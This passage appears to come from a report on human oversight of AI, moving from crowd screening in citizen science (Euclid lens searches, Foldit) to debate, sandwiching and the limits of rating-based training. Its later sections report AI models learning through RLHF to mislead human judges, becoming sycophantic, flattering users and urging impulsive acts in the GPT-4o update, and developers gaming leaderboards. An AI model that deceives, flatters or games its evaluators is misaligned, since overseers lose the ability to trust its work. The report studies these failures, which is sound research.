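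The minimum of six votes protects against hasty rejection. Without it, three "no" votes from people who catch 82% of lenses and wrongly flag 9% of other images would push an image's probability below the limit. The minimum ensures that at least three more people look at the image, and any of them can raise the probability again.

### What the random sample showed

Volunteers inspected the 40,000 random galaxies regardless of how the models had ranked them, and experts graded 31 as definite or probable lenses. At that rate, the full million would contain about 837 lenses. The search had found about 500, or 60% of that number. The models had ranked 21 of the 31 highly enough to pass on, which the team converted into a second estimate of 66%.

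Both figures are uncertain because they depend on 31 lenses. The team's range for the base rate was 0.62 to 0.98 lenses per thousand galaxies, which implies about 670 to 1,065 lenses in all. The search would then have found 47% to 74% of them.

Without the random sample, the team would still have known that volunteers agreed with experts on almost all of the models' best candidates, but it would have had little evidence that those candidates left out a third or more of the lenses. Sixteen lenses in the sample ranked in the volunteers' top 1% but not in any model's top 1%. Some of the lenses that volunteers ranked higher than the models did were off-centre in the image or surrounded by other objects.

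The sample was itself incomplete. It included only lenses that volunteers noticed, so it left out arcs too faint for either people or software to detect. It also came from galaxies that had already passed the brightness cut, which the team estimated had removed about 90% of galaxies and a quarter of the lenses.

### When experts run out of time

The next Euclid search, described in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, November 2026), covered about 2,000 square degrees. Five improved models ranked 68 million galaxies. The team then showed 6,975 volunteers the 220,000 most promising galaxies and 50,000 random ones. Volunteers first answered yes or no, then graded the images that had scored well. After that, 67 experts graded about 30,000 candidates and accepted 15,072 as definite or probable lenses, which is about half,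 compared with 7% in the first search.

The team would have preferred to show the 50,000 random galaxies directly to experts, but that would have more than doubled the experts' work. Only one galaxy in several thousand is a lens, so a sample small enough for experts would have contained hardly any lenses. The team therefore used volunteers to check the models. To check the volunteers, experts examined random samples of about 1,000 and 2,000 images from the two volunteer stages, including images that volunteers had rejected.

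These samples allowed Lines and colleagues to estimate how many definite and probable lenses each stage had lost.

| Stage | Lenses lost | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 5,300 | 400 to 21,700 |
| Volunteers, yes or no | 7,100 | 3,900 to 11,700 |
| Volunteers, grading | 7,000 | 6,350 to 7,780 |

Overall, the search found about 81% of the definite lenses, but only 43% of definite and probable lenses together. (The lower figures given earlier leave out two areas that the team had searched first.)

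The volunteers lost lenses largely because the experts could grade so few images. In the first search, an image went forward if its probability stayed above 1 in 100,000. In the second, it needed a probability of at least 1 in 100, 20 times its starting value, just to reach the grading stage. The search lost more lenses than there were non-lenses among the images the experts graded, so even if every one of those images had contained a lens, the experts would not have had time to see all the lenses.

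The range for the models is so wide because the random sample contained very few lenses that they had missed, and no definite ones. Each galaxy in the sample represented more than a thousand others, so the team could not rule out that the models had missed several thousand definite lenses.

Every extra stage also loses some targets. If three stages each pass 80% of lenses, only 51% get through all three. The team therefore sent the models' and volunteers' highest-scoring images straight to the experts. Holloway and colleagues report that 60% of the definite lenses found went directly from the models to the experts, and the rest depended on volunteers.

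The researchers had retrained the models on lenses that earlier versions had found. Repeating this could gradually narrow a search to the kinds of lens the software already detects. Holloway and colleagues checked the random sample for this bias, and added simulated lenses of many kinds to the training images. A company would face the same risk if it trained a filter on the faults its previous filter caught.

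Giving volunteers more of the grading could save expert time. In the Euclid grading project, Holloway and colleagues found that one researcher's grade was worth only about 1.9 volunteers' grades, at least on images without a lens. Lines and colleagues expect that later searches will probably have to automate the final grading too, because they see little chance of recruiting many more experts.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

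In a pilot, Beta Catchers, the Alzheimer's project, needed 30 volunteers per image to match experts. Michelucci and colleagues attribute this to the software that merges volunteers' marks, which uses only the distance between them. They propose letting the software merge marks that are very close together and keep those that are far apart separate. For the pairs in between, a volunteer would look at the tissue and press "same" or "different".

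The team labelled 300 pairs by eye to set the limits. For small, round plaques, the software would merge marks up to 15 pixels apart and separate those at least 30 pixels apart. The upper limit was 80 pixels for lesions in blood vessels because they are larger. These limits settled 99.2% of the plaque pairs and 85.5% of the blood-vessel pairs in the pilot data. On the labelled pairs, the error rate was almost zero for plaques and about 0.7% for blood vessels.

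The team estimates that the project would then need only ten volunteers per image. It assumes that wrong merges cause about two-thirds of the variance in the crowd's results. Removing them would leave one-third of the variance, and variance is inversely proportional to the number of volunteers, so ten people would do as well as 30 do now. Volunteers' total time per image would fall from 30 minutes to about 10.5, including half a minute for the "same or different" questions.

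This is a projection, and the team had not yet tried the new task with volunteers when it published the figures. The assumption about variance matters much more than the extra questions. If wrong merges caused only one-third of the variance, the project would still need 20 volunteers. The extra questions are unlikely to be a problem, because they would add less than three minutes per image even if five people had to answer each one.

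AI developers could use the same approach when raters highlight errors in a long answer. Software could merge highlights that overlap almost completely, and a person could decide whether those that are only close together refer to the same mistake.

### How AI changes the volunteers' role

Volunteers in the original Galaxy Zoo looked at everything, but in the Euclid searches they mostly looked at what software had selected and checked a small sample of the rest. They also supplied training data, and the first Euclid search alone produced about 900,000 human judgments for retraining the models.

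Using AI to filter out empty images can make volunteering more interesting, but AI can also drive volunteers away. Fortson and colleagues warn that it may leave people with tasks too simple or too complex, and that having AI handle conversations with volunteers may save scientists time but make volunteers feel distant from the project. Still, they cite a 2022 study by Gal and colleagues in which Galaxy Zoo volunteers strongly preferred to work alongside machines when given the choice.

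The effect of machine help on volunteers' learning seems to depend on the design. In Gravity Spy, a project on gravitational-wave data, an AI model guides volunteers through gradually harder tasks, and volunteers find new classes of object that help improve the model. By contrast, one study found that novice birdwatchers learned less when they used Merlin, eBird's identification app. This is also a concern for AI oversight, since raters who always start from a machine's suggestion may get little practice at judging without it.

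Filters also reduce the chance of accidental discoveries. Software had labelled most of the Green Peas as stars, and volunteers noticed them only because they were looking at the images anyway. Some Galaxy Zoo researchers now use software to pick out unusual images and ask volunteers which ones are interesting. That may recover some of these discoveries, but only if the software selects images that people would also find unusual.

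Volunteers can still notice things outside their assigned task when a project lets them report what they see. In 2024, people classifying the shapes of galaxies in 140,000 Euclid images also flagged 814 possible gravitational lenses. Experts judged 75 of them to be definite or probable lenses, according to Walmsley and colleagues.

### A worked example for AI outputs

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system produces a million outputs a day, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. An automatic filter passes 2% of the outputs to a crowd, including 65% of the faults, which is similar to the models' performance in the first Euclid search. The crowd then sends experts 90% of the faults it sees and 2% of everything else.

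| Stage | Outputs | Serious faults |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the AI | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Sent to the crowd | 20,000 | 65 |
| Sent to experts | about 457 | about 58 |

If ten people spend 30 seconds on each output, the crowd's work takes about 1,670 hours a day, or the full working day of about 210 people. Without the filter, it would take more than 83,000 hours. Retiring easy items early would cut the 1,670 hours to 1,200 if items averaged 7.2 votes, as they did in Euclid. The experts have a manageable job, since about one in eight of the outputs they receive has a serious fault. At ten minutes per output, they need about 76 hours a day.

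The 90% is probably too high, because only about one in 300 of the outputs the crowd sees has a serious fault, and people tend to miss more targets when they are rare. If the crowd missed 30% of the faults, experts would receive about 45 of them.

Even a perfect crowd could find at most 65 faults, because the filter has already removed the other 35. Nobody would know that number without checking the outputs the filter rejected. A random sample of 5,000 outputs a day would contain half a fault on average, and on about 61% of days it would contain none. Overseers could therefore infer almost nothing about how many faults the filter misses from a sample with no faults.

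The developer could combine the checks over time. After 60 days, the checks would have covered 300,000 outputs and about 30 faults, roughly as many targets as the first Euclid sample contained. They would add about 417 hours of rating a day, a quarter more than the crowd's existing work. If the filter had caught 20 of the 30 faults, the developer could say only that it catches between half and four-fifths of faults. The AI system might also have changed during those two months.

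Planting faults would produce more data, but may not test a filter fairly. Lines and colleagues did not use simulated lenses to measure what their models missed, because the models score simulated lenses very differently from real ones. Planted faults might likewise be unusually easy or hard for a filter to detect.

A developer could also check more of the outputs that the filter only narrowly rejected. Holloway and colleagues did something similar in a trial area, showing volunteers all of each model's top 2,000 galaxies, half of the next 4,000 and a quarter of the next 8,000, plus about 30,000 random ones. Each lens found in the group sampled at one in four then counts as four. Sampling this way finds more targets for the same amount of work, but faults that the filter scores as completely harmless would still turn up only in the random sample.

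## Can non-experts judge work they could not do themselves?

A crowd can screen items for experts only if its members can tell good items from bad ones. In most volunteer projects they can, because they just have to recognize what they're looking for. Someone who couldn't explain how gravity bends light can still learn to recognize a lensed galaxy from a few examples. But a wrong proof, program or medical argument can look exactly like a correct one. To find the fault, a rater has to understand what each part is for and whether it works.

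### Designing proteins for a score

Some volunteers do work that seems to require expert understanding. Foldit, a free online game released in 2008, lets players fold a three-dimensional model of a protein. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. Software called Rosetta estimates the energy of each player's model and turns it into a score, so players can see whether a change helped without knowing the chemistry. According to *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, players given laboratory data built models at least as good as those of trained crystallographers, who work out molecular structures.

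Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues (2019), in *De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, asked players to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Players started with a straight chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and had seven days to find a folded shape and a sequence that would hold it. The researchers used a separate calculation to reject sequences that might fold into some other shape, then made 146 of the remaining designs in the laboratory. About two-thirds of these were top-scoring designs that nobody had inspected by eye.

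The first winning designs were useless because they were long spirals with low energy but no core to hold them in one shape. The team added new rules, including one that required a minimum share of the amino acids to be buried inside. Players then made compact bundles of spirals, and of the first 12 tested, 6 folded properly.

These bundles scored so well that players stopped trying anything else. The team therefore limited spirals to half of each protein. The next designs also scored well, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them by eye from experts' work, but only 4 of the 37 they tested folded properly.

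Rosetta's score was at fault because it underestimated the energy of certain strained shapes. Professional Rosetta users hadn't noticed because they built their designs from pieces of natural proteins, which rarely contain such shapes. Players provided the clue when they noticed a discrepancy in the game's design tools, Koepnick and Haydon recall in *Protein design by citizen scientists* (2019). After the team corrected the energy calculation and added better tools, 46 of 97 designs folded properly.

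Foldit therefore shows that non-experts can produce expert-level work, but it offers little evidence that they can judge it. Software ranked the designs, and laboratory tests showed when the software was wrong. Most of the designs looked impressive but didn't work, and the team needed the tests to find that out.

A score also has to be based on enough information. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes a puzzle in which players couldn't get close to a protein's true shape without experimental data, but reached it once the researchers gave them a map from an electron microscope.

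Even with such data, a better score doesn't guarantee improvement in every respect. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025), players tried to repair 58 flawed protein models from a public database. They submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle, and the researchers used the game's score to shortlist them. Overall structural quality improved in 43 cases, partly because fewer atoms overlapped. But the models' fit to the original experimental data changed significantly in only eight, improving in four and worsening in four.

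Experts have to do more of the judging when a score is not enough to tell which work is good. In *Drugit*, a version of Foldit for designing drugs, players proposed several thousand molecules that might attach to a particular protein. Software and a panel of experts chose which ones to make and test. One of the tested molecules attached to the protein as its designer had intended.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that amateurs submitted some of the complete proofs in a public contest for AI-assisted mathematics. If a proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, whoever wrote it. But the contest also received 4,802 pages of proofs in ordinary language, which are much harder to check.

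Even a formal check leaves some work for people who understand the subject. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the computer verifies the statement as encoded. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematicians intended.

### Questioning the AI

Many AI answers have no reliable automatic check, so researchers have tested whether non-experts can judge them with an AI's help. In the 2022 sandwiching experiments by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with an unreliable chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than people without its help.

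Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those results in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the chatbot's when they didn't.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions on a test, and a chatbot is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. The person would score 80% by copying the chatbot only when unsure. If the chatbot improved until it answered correctly every question the person could, this strategy would score no higher than the chatbot alone.

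Recchia and colleagues then tested 192 people recruited online on topics they were unlikely to know. Each person answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People scored 55% before talking to a chatbot and 71% afterwards. The chatbot's own answers were right on three of the four questions, so people would have scored 75% by copying it every time.

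Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

In 72 cases, people answered correctly even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. These methods may stop working on an AI that is consistently wrong.

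### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. Participants first saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right most of the time. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

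| Group | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and online research | 53 | 74% |
| AI's answer, research questions and online research | 53 | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |
| AI's answer alone | none | 75% |

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and finding that some are true may make the conclusion seem better supported than it is. The pattern remained in the later part of the study, when people earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

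The results also suggest that a larger crowd would have helped little. Among people who saw the AI's answer without the research questions, individual scores had a standard deviation of four percentage points. If each person independently had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. The narrower spread suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

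Extra checking doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people supervised an AI coding agent whose program contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in how it handled refunds. In 65 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required one. Some still missed the defect after a check had produced evidence of it. They did better in a second round, apparently because they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better, not because they checked more often.

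### Evidence without a verdict

An AI assistant may help more if it shows evidence without stating a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least confident about. About 72 people worked alone, and about as many saw each version of the AI's research.

When the AI was right about a sentence, showing people its search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

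The researchers then combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had not seen the evidence. So the crowd improved on an AI that was more accurate overall than they were, which the participants in Recchia's experiments had failed to do.

Two differences may explain the contrast. Recchia's participants knew the AI's answer before they began their research, while Jain's evidence group did not see the AI's verdict. The tasks also differed. A layperson can often compare a factual claim with a quotation, but may not understand a legal rule even after finding it.

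In a later round, more practised raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence lowered it. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether an assistant still helps its raters.

### Hearing both sides

In a debate, a second AI argues against an answer, which gives people a reason to doubt it. In early experiments, judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short arguments for both sides did not help. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used longer debates between people who could quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that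 human judges were right 88% of the time when AIs debated, compared with 60% without a debate.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can also read the story, so some of the gain probably came from finding the right passage for them rather than helping them reason about it.

Two later experiments tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. They made 448 judgments in each format.

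For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five versions of a debate experiment. The debates covered little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their topic.

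| Experiment | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped mostly by keeping people from giving up correct beliefs. People with mainstream views changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. When people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only about half kept their answer.

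The 2026 result is harder to interpret. Debate produced a significant improvement, but the final score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Each of the two groups had only about 80 to 90 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

Both experiments made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would score 50%. An ordinary AI argues for the answer it rates most likely, so a judge who always trusted it would be as accurate as the AI. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had helped human judges beat the accuracy they would get by always trusting a modern frontier model. Neither debate experiment with human judges made this comparison.

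Using more judges improved accuracy only slightly beyond what individuals achieved with debate. Across the debate and discussion groups in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, individuals were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate. Groups reached 62.5% by majority vote, or 65.3% when people's votes counted in proportion to their stated confidence. Discussing the debate with one another barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

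Judges' confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they supplied only 28% of the verdicts. A developer could send the less confident verdicts to experts, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

### When the judges are AI models

In the May 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, weaker AI models, not people, judged stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. Across five pairs of models, the researchers compared debate with a setup in which the judge heard only from the model that had written the solution. They scored the judges with equal weight on identifying correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised the scores by about 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two.

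Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, so a developer might save money by asking for one independent criticism instead of a full debate.

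It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. When the researchers hadn't given the models any particular beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Google's much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Judging one piece at a time

Another approach is to give each person a piece small enough to understand. Ought, a research organisation, tested this with short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Ought reported in 2020 that this exposed some false claims whose arguments contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

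In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI to summarise whole books using human judgments of small pieces of the task. People who had read the books then rated the summaries. About 5% of the AI's summaries matched the average quality of human-written ones, so the method could produce good summaries of whole books, but not reliably.

These results suggest that someone still has to understand a task to split it into pieces that make sense alone. In Ought's test, a participant might also have called a step invalid only because the context that justified it was missing.

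### Specialists who can only say "no"

In partitioned human supervision, which Yin and colleagues proposed in October 2025, one specialist per question confirms or rules out a randomly chosen option from their own field, so nobody has to judge the whole answer. If K is the number of options per question and q is the share of ruled-out options that the AI avoided choosing, the formula given earlier, (K − 1)q − (K − 2), estimates the AI's accuracy. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the AI's true accuracy over many repeated samples.

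Suppose there are 400 questions with four options each. About 100 specialists will, by chance, be asked about the correct option and say "yes", while 300 will say "no". If the AI avoided the ruled-out option on 270 of those 300 questions, q is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. If the AI also chose 70 of the 100 confirmed options, the "yes" answers give a separate estimate of 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, reduces the standard error to about 3.4 points.

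"No" answers become much less informative as the number of options grows. With 16 options, an AI that is right only 20% of the time would still avoid the ruled-out option about 95% of the time. When Yin and colleagues tested the method on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates based only on "no" answers had a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The researchers generated the specialists' answers from answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so their tests support the mathematics but don't show how reliably a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. The method estimates how often an AI is right overall but doesn't identify most of its individual mistakes. Still, Yin and colleagues used this kind of feedback to choose between automatically generated designs for AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed several designed by hand.

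The options also have to divide the problem cleanly. Yin and colleagues suggest asking engineers whether a software fault comes from the part they maintain. If the fault comes from how two parts interact, each engineer might honestly answer "no".

### Choosing tasks for a crowd

Crowds can judge work without much help when the evidence is visible and people can learn from examples what to look for. This is true of many image tasks and probably of some faults in AI answers, such as an insult or a failure to follow a simple instruction. A crowd can also produce difficult work without having to judge it if there is a reliable test of the results, as in Foldit.

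With help, laypeople can judge some claims they couldn't assess alone. The best evidence is for factual claims they can check against a quotation. Debate also seems to help, though it helps human judges only modestly when no text is hidden from them. Specialists may be able to measure an AI's accuracy on a problem none of them could solve, if the problem divides neatly between their fields.

Adding raters helps least when spotting a fault requires knowledge that most of them lack. If 5% of raters understand why a medical argument fails and the rest find it convincing, a crowd of 1,000 will approve it by about 950 votes to 50. A developer could read the objections instead of counting them, but would need an expert to tell which were sound. Showing every rater the same AI's verdict could widen the margin by persuading some of the 50 to approve the argument.

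Finding better judges may help more than adding average ones. In Recchia's experiment, two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers. Luck alone would rarely produce two scores that high among ten people. Gold items, which are test questions with known answers, could identify such people, as long as experts can still write questions they know the answers to.

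## What happens when the thing being judged adapts to its judges?

Gold items measure how well a rater judges a project's current material. Galaxies will look much the same next year, so astronomers can keep trusting the result. But an AI trained on people's ratings changes in whatever way raises those ratings, and raters who caught most of its mistakes before training may catch far fewer afterwards.

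### How training makes mistakes harder to see

In this invented example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. Raters catch 80% of obvious mistakes and 20% of subtle ones. Training penalises the mistakes raters catch, so it mostly removes the obvious ones. The result depends on what replaces them.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes caught | Mistakes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
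| Before training | 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 |
| After, if correct answers replace them | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| After, if subtle mistakes replace them | 5 | 95 | 23 | 77 |

Raters object less often after training in both cases, so a developer who looked only at ratings would see an improvement. But the AI is better only in the first case. In the second, it is wrong as often as before, and more than twice as many mistakes get past the raters. Their skill hasn't changed, but the share of mistakes they catch has fallen from 68% to 32% or 23%, and the developer could not have predicted either drop from old gold items.

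A simple formula shows when ratings are likely to mislead. Treat an answer's rating as its true quality plus the raters' error, and suppose that the two vary independently and follow bell curves. Let Q be the variance in quality among the answers the AI could give, and E the variance in the raters' error. When training favours the highest-rated answers, the average share of the rise in ratings that comes from better quality is

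Q / (Q + E).

If the variance in answer quality (Q) equals the variance in rater error (E), half of the apparent improvement is real. If the AI can't work out the right answer, its possible answers hardly differ in quality, so Q is close to zero and nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from rater error. Adding raters reduces the random part of E but not the errors they share, such as favoring long answers.

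Training can easily reward an AI for eliciting some of the mistakes its evaluators share. In *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of how people evaluate AI answers, fluent and well-organised answers led evaluators to fill in gaps and overlook contradictions. When the AI lacked the requested information, it often offered something related instead of saying so, and evaluators rarely marked the answer down.

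Agreement with the user is another example. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that people tend to judge agreeable answers as better, so a reward model learns to treat agreement as part of quality. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this bias. Research reviewed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that the bias is why some kinds of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) increase after training on human feedback.

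### Judging an AI before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how well people judged an AI before and after its training. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through a freelancing website, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the text. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

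The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in a standard set. This imitated the students, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study.

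| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the AI's accuracy, but people approved its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one reading condition, their judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The last column covers only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be explained by training removing the easy mistakes. The students also spent slightly longer on the later programs, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

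In the programming task, people's verdicts correlated at 0.49 with whether a program was correct and at 0.63 with one another. If people had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. People must have been responding to something besides correctness, and training could reward that too. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the AI became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

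### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the software behind these results. It had cut the reading texts so short that the AI could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model was given none of the text, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. When they reran the training, the AI learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In terms of the formula, Q was close to zero.

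The critics then fixed the condition that used general human preferences. They gave both models the full text and switched to a newer AI that could handle that length and reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the texts short again, the newer AI's accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three conditions and did not repeat the human judgments, so their result doesn't show how easily people would spot the remaining mistakes. It does suggest that the original figures overstate what happens in ordinary training. Wen's team told Chandna's team that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often lack information too. That doesn't describe most chatbot training well, but it fairly describes an AI attempting something beyond its ability for people who can't check the result.

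### Why noisy ratings can still work

The repaired experiment supports a broader defence of crowd ratings, that developers have trained useful systems on them despite their errors. Its reward model was trained on general preferences, not on an answer key for these texts, and training the AI with it still led the AI to answer many more questions correctly.

Training on inaccurate ratings can work as long as the ratings favour better answers on average, among the answers the AI is able to give. Random mistakes slow training down, but they don't push it consistently in any direction. Developers also combine ratings with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct, which can limit the effect of a bias that raters share.

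The defence is strongest while the AI has plenty of room to improve and raters can recognise the improvement. It is weaker when raters share a preference that conflicts with quality, as when users are mistaken but want to be told they are right. Past success is therefore limited evidence about tasks that raters can't check.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how the balance between reward signals can fail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company still considered this feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

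OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. Besides flattering people, the new version encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial before release was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, much the same kinds of approval that training had rewarded. The expert testers who felt that something was off used a different standard. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when trial results look good. It called its explanation an early assessment, so how much the rating buttons contributed is uncertain.

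More recent evidence suggests that approval is still a poor guide to accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and assigned each of 398 people to one version. Some participants discussed policy questions with it, and others asked for feedback on emails they had written. A separate test measured how often each version gave true answers when a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answer.

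The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 81.9% on that test, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet people found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. A version told to agree with users scored only 8.7%, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version with no special instructions. Participants never saw the test, so they may have disliked the accurate version's manner. Even so, a developer who trained on these ratings would get little warning if the AI's score fell from 59.6% towards 8.7%.

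### Choosing the version that voters prefer

A developer can also adapt an AI to its judges by making several versions and releasing the one with the best ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten in early 2025. Arena published scores only for models that companies released.

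The highest of many scores is partly luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the gap was within the margin of error, but a developer who picks the highest score will tend to pick one that is too high. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical copies will be about 20 points too high on average. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%.

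The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. It also said that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until the score had 2,000 new votes.

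New votes remove the luck from a version's score, but not the effect of its real appeal to voters. If one version wins because it is more flattering, the next 2,000 voters will probably prefer it too. Arena says helping companies find their best model is good. The programmer Simon Willison objected that letting companies test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores encourages them to game the ranking.

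Access to voters' questions may also help companies. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and is marked by an AI. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, although that doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score.

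### Sabotage and false records

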